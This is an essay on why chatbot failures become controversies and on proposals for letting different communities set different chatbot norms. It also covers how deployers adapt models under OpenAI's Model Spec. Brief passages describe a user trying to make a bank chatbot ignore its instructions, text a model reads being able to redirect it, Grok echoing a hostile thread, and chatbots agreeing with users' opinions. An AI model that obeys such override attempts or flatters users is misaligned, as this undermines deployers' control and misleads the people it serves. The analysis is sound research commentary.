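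The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a chatbot is bland because of averaging, the company can record which audience each rater has in mind and train the chatbot to use that information. If it is bland because the company wants it to sound like an employee, those records won't help, and the rubric will have to be rewritten. A comedy company would have good reason to rewrite it, but a company offering one chatbot to schools, offices and comedians might prefer to keep it.

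## Why rare failures become public controversies

No training method makes a chatbot follow its rubric every time. If a chatbot gives *N* replies a day and each has the same small chance *p* of failing, the expected number of failures a day is *Np*. The chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*Np*), if one failure doesn't make another more likely.

*N* is very large for the most popular chatbots. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users.

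Suppose one reply in ten million is shocking enough to start a scandal if people hear about it. This rate is made up, but 2.5 billion replies a day would then include 250 such replies, and a day without any would be practically impossible.

### The same traffic in a thousand apps

Now suppose that 1,000 equally popular apps share those messages, and that each reply is as likely to fail as before:

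| | One chatbot | Each of 1,000 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a day | 2.5 billion | 2.5 million |
| Expected failures a day | 250 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | Practically 100% | 22% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a week | Practically 100% | 83% |

An app's owner would see a failure about once every four days and might think the app was fairly safe. But the apps together would still produce 250 failures a day, spread over about 220 of them. Splitting the traffic changes which company gets blamed. The apps need a lower *p* to reduce the total, or milder failures to reduce the harm if *p* stays the same.

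Some requests are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by giving each request its own chance of failure. It calculates the chance of at least one failure by multiplying the chances that each reply is fine and subtracting the result from 1. The expected number of failures is the sum of the requests' individual chances of failure, so moving a risky request to another app doesn't reduce the total across both apps unless the new app handles that request better.

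Failures may also come in clusters. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each reply as an independent trial but warns that replies from the same system may be correlated. If a careless update caused 25,000 failures on one day in every hundred, and there were none on the other 99, the average would still be 250 a day. Separate apps would help contain a mistake in one app's system prompt, but a mistake in the base model could affect all thousand apps at once.

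### Most failures go unnoticed

To measure how often ChatGPT breaks some of OpenAI's rules, the company's researchers ran automated graders on about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). For every 100,000 replies, the graders flagged 39 for hateful content, 63 for harassment and 110 for disallowed sexual content.

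If the rate for hateful content applied to 2.5 billion replies, ChatGPT would produce almost a million hateful replies a day. This extrapolation is rough because the graders make mistakes and the researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, ChatGPT would produce nearly 10,000 hateful replies a day, far more than the number of chatbot scandals newspapers report.

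The expected number of controversies is therefore *Npq*, where *q* is the chance that a failure becomes a controversy. Since *q* must be tiny, a small change in what people notice and share can affect the number of controversies as much as a large change in the chatbot. The rate of hateful content more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and doubled with GPT-5.4, but counting scandals in the news would have been unlikely to reveal those changes.

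A very low failure rate doesn't protect a company from controversy either. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above search results to everyone in the United States. Quartz reported that within a week users were sharing summaries that told people to eat a rock a day and add glue to pizza. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, that it had found harmful, obscene or similar content on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. That figure may not include the glue advice, which was bad but didn't obviously breach Google's policy.

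Companies can't find every such failure before release. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%. Forecasting can help a little. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to estimate the highest risk among 90,000 requests, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They didn't test whether the method works for rude responses.

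### Provocation and screenshots

Many failures become known because someone was looking for them. Google noticed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread.

Chatbots generate replies partly at random. Broadwater cites research in which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same harmful request. Repeating a prompt therefore raises the chance of getting an outrageous reply. If a prompt produces one in 1% of tries, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. That person can then post only the outrageous reply, so readers don't see the others.

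Criticizing a company for a provoked reply can still be fair. Google's summary about rocks relied on a satirical article, and a system that mistakes satire for advice could also mislead someone with a sincere question. Google responded by limiting its use of humorous content. But if a reply takes 100 attempts and an elaborate trick to produce, an ordinary user is unlikely to receive it by accident.

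A screenshot usually shows only the last exchange, without the failed attempts, the system prompt or any earlier messages. A line from a story, such as the QAnon narrator's, can therefore look like the chatbot's own opinion.

A fake screenshot can also start a controversy without any failure by the system. Quartz described a viral summary that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google didn't mention the bridge in its post, but said that people had faked summaries giving dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. It encouraged readers to check screenshots by running the searches themselves. This works less well for a chatbot, whose reply may depend on saved memories and chance, so a harmless reply doesn't prove that the screenshot was forged.

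Tay and Grok needed no screenshots, since strangers could see their public posts immediately and had little reason to doubt that they were real.

### What the news picks up

Public databases of AI failures rely mainly on news reports, so they reflect what journalists notice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps a case must pass to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. One of the paper's examples of a case likely to pass every step is an American chatbot producing a shocking reply that goes viral and leads the company to issue a statement.

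Harms that develop slowly are much harder to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single reportable event. A chatbot that gradually discourages a lonely teenager from seeing friends may therefore get less attention than one that swears at a journalist.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI emphasizes caution more than news elsewhere does, although much of the difference reflects a generally more negative style of reporting. However, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that only 19.1% of 91,930 English-language articles about AI mentioned negative impacts. But when reporters write about a single chatbot reply, it is usually an inappropriate one.

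### Who gets the blame

People tend to treat a chatbot's reply as the company's own speech, in line with Douek's distinction between hosting material and producing it. The glue suggestion came from a forum, but it appeared in a summary that Google had produced. Google also treats its summaries as its own speech. Even when it denied that the faked ones were real, it said they implied that "we returned dangerous results".

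People often divide the blame more finely when researchers ask them directly. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants thought an AI system involved in hiring had weaker obligations than its developer or its user (average ratings of 2.66, 4.10 and 4.03 respectively). Those who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgements also blamed the system less.

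*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. That finding is consistent with public anger at companies even when a user provoked the chatbot's reply. The evidence is indirect, though, because judging a hiring system or an apology is different from coming across an offensive screenshot.

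Blame becomes harder to assign when many companies build apps on one base model, because the public could blame the user who asked, the deployer whose name is on the app, or the company that trained the model. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* discusses Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for a machine's failure. A small comedy company could be blamed in a similar way if it wrote a sensible system prompt and the base model did not follow it.

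Some researchers' counting rules would have the same effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links each incident to the product's provider and deployer but not to the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. Changing this rule did not change the study's results. But if apps built on shared models became much more common, a similar count could make a model's provider look safer simply because the failures were attributed to other companies.

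A company that is easy to blame may still not respond publicly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures. The database's editors had tagged a formal public response in only 48 of them, though they began tagging responses only in 2023. Many cases in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Microsoft's apology for Tay and Google's post about its summaries are therefore unusual, even among failures that made the news.

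### What incident databases can show

The size of a database depends heavily on how its editors collect cases. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, and its editors group reports of the same event under one number, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It processes the articles in four-day windows, so it may count an event again if newspapers cover it again a week later.

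A few people also have a large influence on the AI Incident Database. 123 named contributors supplied about 84% of its submissions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that the politics, nationality and other characteristics of submitters and reviewers may affect what gets into such databases. That matters for chatbot controversies because a conservative and a progressive may disagree about whether a reply did harm.

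Changes in the number of reported incidents over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI is attracting attention, and that reporting may fall as AI becomes routine. A rising count could therefore mean that chatbots are getting worse, more people are using them, or more journalists are writing about them.

Mengesha and colleagues compared the recorded and estimated numbers of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

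The number of database entries thus rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds. Conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Someone who looked only at the database might think chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers have only medium confidence in the trend.

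The databases are useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen and how companies respond to it, but they are a poor basis for comparing how often general-purpose and specialised chatbots fail. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents for a general-purpose chatbot and one for a bank's help desk chatbot. If the general-purpose chatbot gives 1,000 times as many replies, the bank's chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents per reply. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a bank's failures are probably more likely to go unrecorded, and the real gap could be wider still.

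## Proposals to let different uses and communities have different norms

Researchers who think one standard of conduct can't suit everybody disagree about what to do instead. A company could limit what its chatbot discusses, train it to present many views, let other groups adapt it, or let each user adjust it. It could also combine these approaches, but each gives power to different people.

### A role for the chatbot

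Kempt and colleagues propose keeping general-purpose chatbots but restricting the topics they may discuss. They point out that people don't have completely open conversations either, because what we can say depends on who we are talking to, who else is present and what manners require. The goal of building a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone is therefore stranger than it may seem.

A simple list of forbidden topics could repeat Microsoft's mistake with Zo, a chatbot that wouldn't discuss the Torah even when the mention was neutral. Kempt and colleagues propose three requirements for setting better limits. *Positionality* means that the chatbot has a default role in a conversation. They want it to act as a chatbot by default rather than imitate a human, and to refuse some of the other roles users ask it to play. *Acceptability* means that a company leaves only risks it could reasonably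 ask every user to accept, and is stricter the more people use the product. It also applies to users' requests, some of which are unacceptable whatever the chatbot replies. *Value alignment* means that the chatbot's behaviour fits its purpose. Nobody can check this until the company and the public agree on a purpose, and Kempt and colleagues suspect that the company's goals conflict with the public's.

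They suggest testing a chatbot against these requirements with challenge sets, which are difficult examples that researchers write by hand. Machine translation researchers already use them to find errors that ordinary training doesn't fix. A challenge set for appropriateness would include messages to which even a harmless reply can be a bad one, such as a user's mention of a grandmother's death. A bank could write a set for its help desk fairly easily, because it knows what the chatbot is for. For a general-purpose chatbot, whoever wrote the set would have to decide which political remarks deserve a rebuke, and audiences would disagree about those decisions too.

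Kempt and colleagues also admit that if a user invents an elaborate enough story, almost any reply is appropriate within it, however harmful the reply would be outside it. A chatbot with a firm default role could refuse to play along, but that would bring back the problem of the novelist and the QAnon narrator.

### One model with many views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) want a single model to represent more people's values, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines three ways to do this. To compare them, suppose that 60% of adults in a country think eating meat is morally fine, 30% think it is wrong and 10% are unsure.

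An *Overton-pluralistic* model would give all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A *steerably pluralistic* model would answer from whatever perspective someone asked it to adopt, so an assistant for a Jain community could argue from the Jain teaching against harming animals. A *distributionally pluralistic* model would give each answer as often as the population does. If 60% of people thought eating meat was fine and 30% thought it was wrong, the model would call it fine in about 600 of 1,000 conversations and wrong in about 300.

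Distributional pluralism would do little to prevent offence, because a vegetarian and a butcher would each get an opinion picked at random. A chatbot designed this way would also express harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the approach for uses such as simulating surveys, but say it may be undesirable in customer support. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that somebody has to choose which population the chatbot reflects, which could be the whole world, a local community or a group of experts, and that copying a population's opinions may also copy its inequalities.

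Ordinary training seems to push models away from this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared people's answers to survey questions with those of several models before and after training such as RLHF. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, with 0 meaning identical distributions. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for one version of Google's Gemma, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2. Those models are old, but the result fits the narrowing that strong training produces in theory.

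An Overton-pluralistic reply looks more useful for controversial questions, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree with it. A developer could add further limits, for example to exclude unsafe answers. If the limits are too loose, the chatbot gives fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Stating how much support each answer has could reduce this problem, but it won't satisfy people who object to presenting both sides at all, as some do with abortion.

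Developers can build such a model in more than one way. In an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, a base model worked with smaller models for particular communities, and another model merged their views into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several views by itself.

Steerable pluralism comes closest to context-specific deployment, because a deployer could choose the perspective for a whole product. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for it, including reward models for individual users and training a model to learn a group's preferences from a few examples. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can produce a stereotype. If a company steers a chatbot towards "conservatives", it may get a caricature that many conservatives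 would find insulting.

### Giving more weight to the unhappiest user

Sorensen and colleagues also propose that developers predict each rater's score for a reply separately and then choose openly how to combine the scores. One family of formulas has a setting, α, that controls how much the low scores matter:

combined score = (average of each score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose eight of ten raters give a sharp joke 10 points and two give it 2, while all ten give a mild joke 7. When α is 0, the formula is an ordinary average, and the sharp joke wins by 8.4 to 7. When α is 2, the sharp joke's score falls to about 5.6 and the mild joke wins. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts, so the sharp joke's score approaches 2.

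This is better than letting the Borda count decide without anybody noticing, because the company has to state how much it cares about the people it offends. But it requires much more information about each rater, and it still picks one joke for everybody. Raters may also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

Leibo and colleagues object more broadly that most work on pluralistic alignment tries to make a single AI represent diverse views. They think that if people could choose among many chatbots with different norms, it would matter much less whether any one of them represented everybody.

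### Adapted copies of a base model

Leibo and colleagues propose that a company make a general base model and that other developers and communities adapt copies of it. Those copies could be copied and adapted in turn, forming a family tree. Developers making comedy-writing apps for a religiously conservative country and a secular one would start from the same model but adapt their copies to different norms. Another developer might copy an existing tech support model, because tech support needs much the same norms from one company to the next.

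Leibo and colleagues propose that the provider of the base model remain responsible for what they call the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while deployers handle "secondary aspects of appropriateness" for their own uses. Users and governments would also have a say. Leibo and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which many centres of partial authority share the work of making and enforcing rules. They take the term from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources.

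| Who decides | What they would control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own assistant, within everyone else's limits | Asking for blunter criticism |
| Deployers and communities | Manners for one use or audience | Allowing crude jokes in a comedy app |
| Base-model provider | Fundamental safeguards and guidelines for deployers | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| Governments | Standards for the technology and for the other levels | Requiring a company to disclose its rules |

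Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a philosophical case for letting norms differ in *Societal and technological progress*. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which stitches such as courts, customs and negotiation hold together pieces that stay different. They therefore ask how people with different values can live together, rather than which values an AI should have.

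The case for separate chatbots doesn't depend on such a strong claim. Even if everyone would agree after a few centuries of discussion, a company has to serve customers who disagree now.

Leibo and colleagues also want each community to keep teaching its chatbot, because norms change. Members could correct it directly, or it could learn from watching them correct each other. Tay shows the risk of this, and Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether the people giving feedback are trustworthy and testing new norms before the chatbot follows them. Another risk is that nobody may teach the chatbot, because every member benefits from its good manners and so has a reason to leave the work to someone else. Leibo and colleagues hope that communities can learn from Wikipedia, where volunteers do a lot of this kind of work.

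They also expect competition to help, since users could leave a community whose chatbot they dislike. But they doubt this would always work, because someone whose friends all belong to one network may put up with its chatbot rather than lose touch with them.

### Personalisation within limits

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM study, has worked on a proposal to adapt the chatbot to each person. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines a personalised model as one in which the probability of each next word depends on who the user is as well as on the text so far. It compares choosing among ready-made chatbots to buying a suit off the rack, and personalisation to having one tailored.

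*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of rules. Countries, or groups of countries such as the EU, would set restrictions that nobody else could change. The company offering the chatbot could add its own rules, and users could adjust the chatbot within those limits. The rules would include things a chatbot must do as well as things it must not do. For example, a company might let users choose their chatbot's tone but still require it to present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal.

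Kirk and colleagues would probably let a user have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but not a racist or extremist one. They suggest chatbots might express different political views within the limits of liberal democracy, which would exclude fascism. They recognise that drawing any such boundary is a contentious moral choice.

Leibo and colleagues see less need than Kirk and colleagues to protect outsiders from what an individual's assistant says in private. Leibo and colleagues argue that if someone has programmed an assistant to use racist slurs, other people's norms apply as soon as it talks to anyone else. Kirk and colleagues consider even the private use dangerous, partly because repeated exposure could strengthen the user's prejudice and partly because the user could publish the output.

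Personalisation also takes work, which may be divided unfairly. Kirk and colleagues point out that minorities may have to correct a chatbot more often because its default behaviour suits them less well. A community could share the work by adapting one chatbot for all its members, but it would suit each member less well than a chatbot personalised for them.

### Lessons from social media

Shared block lists and Mastodon's independent servers have let social media users control some of what they see. A third idea is "middleware", meaning independent services that would filter a large network's posts to suit their customers. Mastodon goes further than the other two because its servers can also block each other.

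Mastodon's experience with Gab, a social network popular with the far right, shows the value and limits of decentralised moderation. Gab switched to Mastodon's software in 2019. Mastodon's developers opposed Gab's politics but couldn't stop the switch, since the software was free for anyone to use. Many other servers blocked Gab so that their members didn't have to see its posts, but this didn't change what Gab's users said to each other.

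A Mastodon server can refuse posts from another server, but no community can block a chatbot's reply once a user has copied it into an email or a post under their own name. On the other hand, communities don't each need to run their own network to offer a chatbot, so a user could try several chatbots without losing contact with friends.

X's Community Notes shares control differently. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and the system selects notes that people who often disagree find helpful. Sorensen and colleagues cite it as an example of finding consensus across a divided group. The same approach could help a company choose rules for a general-purpose chatbot, but not where the two sides have no common ground.

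None of this shows that decentralised networks cause fewer controversies than centralised ones. The two kinds of network differ too much in the size and membership of their communities for a fair comparison, and newspapers are much less likely to report a quarrel on a small server.

### Outrage at other people's chatbots

Some people will be angry that a chatbot with different norms exists, even if they never use it, and separate apps don't address that objection.

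Leibo and colleagues reply that people can live with things they disapprove of if they accept how society made the decision. Someone who loses a court case may think the ruling is wrong but obey it because the judge followed a fair procedure. This is a reasonable hope for chatbots, but a company often makes these decisions alone. People who object to an erotic chatbot have little reason to accept the decision if they had no part in making it.

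Leibo and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "the hard problem of toleration". A society can usually tolerate one eccentric person, or that person's assistant, but a large group may find it much harder to tolerate a smaller group that it considers unacceptable. They acknowledge that personalisation doesn't solve this. Separate chatbots might make it worse, because a chatbot with a community's name on it gives that community's opponents an obvious target.

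Critics could also accuse the proposal of relativism, since it lets each group decide what is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues answer that groups can have different norms but still need strong institutions for resolving conflict. They also accept that a society may need to condemn extreme acts such as war crimes to protect its diversity. This reply is weakest for people with little power. If the aim is mainly to prevent destabilising conflict, it may give little reason to object to a chatbot that demeans a minority too weak to cause such conflict. Kempt and colleagues can condemn the chatbot more directly, because they think moral norms apply to every speaker in every context.

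### Extremists can customise too

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned a freely available language model on millions of posts from /pol/, a notoriously hateful board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The resulting model, which he called GPT-4chan, learned to imitate the board's racism, sexism and nihilism. Kilcher then let it post on /pol/ without disclosing that it was a bot. Some users praised its humour and agreed with its opinions, while others argued with it or tried to expose it.

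Because GPT-4chan suited its audience fairly well, it is a difficult case for anyone who wants chatbots to follow local norms. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which restricted access to it and then disabled it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done. But the makers of the original model couldn't take it back, because he already had a copy.

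Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Gab gave a chatbot such instructions in 2024. If a deployer uses the base model through its provider's servers, the provider can refuse the instruction or close the account. Leibo and colleagues are unsure whether it always should, because a powerful company would then be deciding what a smaller community may say. They suggest involving the affected communities in writing a policy, but admit that the problem is very difficult and has no single answer.

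Kirk and colleagues have a clearer reply, because their framework lets governments forbid such a chatbot whatever the company or user wants. But governments disagree too. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but generally legal in the United States, so the same chatbot could be illegal in one country and legal in the other. Laws also don't remove copies of a chatbot from people's computers, although governments can punish people who use those copies to break the law.

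A base-model provider can therefore guarantee its safeguards only while it controls access to the model. Once it lets people download and retrain the model, it has to rely on deployers, websites such as Hugging Face, and the courts. The proposed division of duties works best for companies that keep their models on their own servers, but keeping them there also gives those companies the most power over everyone else.

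### Hearing only your own views

If people choose chatbots that share their values, they may hear fewer opposing opinions. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalised chatbots could confirm people's biases and divide society, as many researchers suspect social media has done. Chatbots already tend to agree with opinions that users express, and companies have a commercial reason to allow this.

Leibo and colleagues report that studies of social media have linked exposure to like-minded sources with polarisation. But some experiments that deliberately showed people more opposing views found no effect on polarisation, and others found that it increased. Forcing everyone to use one neutral chatbot might therefore not bring them closer together. Leibo and colleagues know of no evidence that neutral replies reduce polarisation.

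Leibo and colleagues also think a chatbot may influence opinions less than a social media feed does. If a feed is full of one opinion, users may conclude that all their friends hold it, whereas a chatbot's reply gives them no evidence of what their friends think. This is less reassuring for companion chatbots, which many users treat as friends. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of a man who began swapping racist memes with a friend as a joke and, within about six months, had come to believe what the memes expressed. They fear a companion chatbot that sent similar jokes back could have the same effect.

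As a remedy, they suggest that companion chatbots represent society's wider norms as well as the user's preferences, and object mildly when a user says something hurtful. This reduces the risk but gives up some of the customisation that made the proposal attractive. It also raises the question of who has the right to correct users. Leibo and colleagues say that a law requiring chatbots to correct impolite people would seem fairly dystopian to them, and they leave open how a company could correct its users in a way those users would accept as legitimate.

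Kirk and colleagues would forbid extremist personalisation and could require chatbots to present several viewpoints on contentious subjects. This would make those viewpoints available, but users could still skip the ones they dislike.

### Who answers for a bad reply

Suppose a small company adapts a base model into a blunt fitness coach, and the coach gives a strict calorie target to a teenager with an eating disorder. The company could argue that protecting vulnerable users is a fundamental safeguard and therefore the base-model provider's job. The provider could argue that its model was careful until the company made it blunt. Dividing duties into fundamental and secondary ones doesn't settle this dispute, because the harm came from a coaching style that would have been fine for most customers.

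Kirk and colleagues distinguish the organisation that provides the model, the one that builds the application and the person who uses it. They note that one company may fill the first two roles. OpenAI, for example, fills both for ChatGPT, so it can't blame a separate deployer for what ChatGPT says.

Leibo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for products that do divide the duties. They suggest disclosing the norms that someone has deliberately built into a chatbot. If the fitness company publishes its instructions, outsiders can at least see whether it asked for bluntness without an exception for people at risk. The provider could publish its own safeguards too, and a contract could assign each rule to one company.

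Disclosure still doesn't prove that the model follows the published rules. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines whether language models make decisions the way a particular organisation would. In one kind of decision it tested, models were similarly accurate but differed widely in how closely their way of deciding matched the organisation's. A deployer that checks only the final answers could therefore wrongly believe that a model follows its priorities, and discover the mistake only when an unusual case comes up.

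### Limits set by law

Some rules apply regardless of what deployers or users prefer. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service.

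California requires more if the operator knows that a user is under 18. By default, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for the child or telling the child to take part in sexual conduct. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a person.

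Laws that aren't specifically about companions also limit customisation. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In the United States, online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, generally need a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information, so a company can't freely build a detailed profile of a nine-year-old to make a chatbot more appropriate for them. Sexual abuse images of children remain illegal even if a community approves of them.

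A chatbot could obey all of these laws and still be crude, preachy or politically slanted, so deployers have plenty of room to choose their own norms.

California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the product can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a company can't avoid the law just by calling its companion a comedy app. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, such as a bank's help desk, and video game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A general-purpose chatbot that became a lonely user's confidant might not be exempt.

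Regulation can also discourage specialisation. In 2023 Kempt and colleagues noted that the EU's planned AI Act would classify chatbots designed for uses such as education as high-risk, but general-purpose ones as limited-risk. Schoolchildren can use either kind, so a company could have faced stricter rules for stating its audience than for offering the same model to everyone.

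## How one model is adapted to a context, and how well it complies

A company that wants a blunt fitness coach or a crude comedy assistant can describe the behaviour in a system prompt or fine-tune a model on examples of it. Either way, the base model's maker decides what the company may change, and the maker's earlier training may work against the new behaviour.

### What a prompt may change

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule one of five levels of authority. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

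| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | Only OpenAI | No erotica, with some exceptions |
| Developer | The deployer | A help desk chatbot discusses only the bank's products |
| User | The user or the deployer, by saying so | No insults, unless the user asks for a roast |
| Guideline | The user or the deployer, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

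The bank's rule is an invented example, and the others come from the Spec. If a customer tells the bank's chatbot to ignore its instructions and make a joke about debtors, it should refuse, because the deployer outranks the user. Web pages, quoted posts and other text that the model merely reads have no authority by default. That rule would keep a chatbot from following orders in a hostile thread on X, but it wouldn't have prevented Grok's inappropriate output in July 2025, because Grok's own instructions were to match the thread's tone.

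Under these rules, a comedy company can allow swearing and personal insults. OpenAI's examples include a joke about a professor's height and receding hair. But the company can't allow jokes that demean people for their race, religion or sexuality, even if all its users would find them funny. The model should also refuse to help a user taunt a gay schoolmate.

Companies that build companion chatbots on OpenAI's models have less freedom to adapt them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Deployers can't override root-level rules, even though some customers may want a companion that begs them not to leave.

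OpenAI says it trusts that deployers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition protects people outside the conversation much less, because they aren't customers. Users also may not know which rules a deployer has changed, because they usually can't see the deployer's instructions. OpenAI promises that customisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires local changes. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

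### A request for explicit fiction

Suppose a company builds an app for romance writers on an OpenAI model. The company checks that its customers are adults and uses a prompt to instruct the model to write explicit scenes. A customer asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, a request that OpenAI uses as an example.

Under the 2025 rules, the model should write a story full of sexual tension but leave out the explicit details. The company's instruction can't override the rule against erotica, which is at the system level, because the company has only developer-level authority. The company's age checks don't change this unless OpenAI decides to lift the rule for verified adults.

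If the customer instead pastes in an explicit scene of her own and asks for a translation, the model should comply, provided it adds nothing explicit. It should also answer a factual question about what happens during sex. The rule has an exception for artistic contexts as well, but the story on the train still had to be non-graphic, even though a romance is presumably art. A novelist would have trouble predicting which scenes the model would write.

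OpenAI put its restriction on erotica at the system level, which is for rules that may vary with the product or the user's age, so it can change the restriction later. The company wrote in 2025 that it was exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts", but it later shelved the adult mode it had planned for ChatGPT. The ban on child sexual abuse material applies to every deployment, so no future setting for adults would affect it.

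Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the *Model Spec*, divides authority in a broadly similar way. Deployers can loosen or tighten many of Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, but nobody can lift a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on sexual material involving children. The romance company would have to check the usage policies as well as the constitution to see whether it could offer explicit scenes.

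### Fewer rules about style

OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

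Much as before, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. It also added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms, and a section on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want.

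A bank could benefit from this, because it wouldn't have to list every inappropriate joke. If the model understands how bank staff behave, telling it in one sentence that it works for a bank may be enough. But the bank would find it harder to show that the model had broken a rule. A ban on swearing is easy to check, but two managers could disagree about whether a light remark about overdrafts was unprofessional.

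Examples could settle some of these doubts, and the new Spec has many. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them how to handle difficult cases. Overall, though, he thinks the new version is close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A deployer therefore needs evidence of how models behave when their context changes.

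### A different task, different preferences

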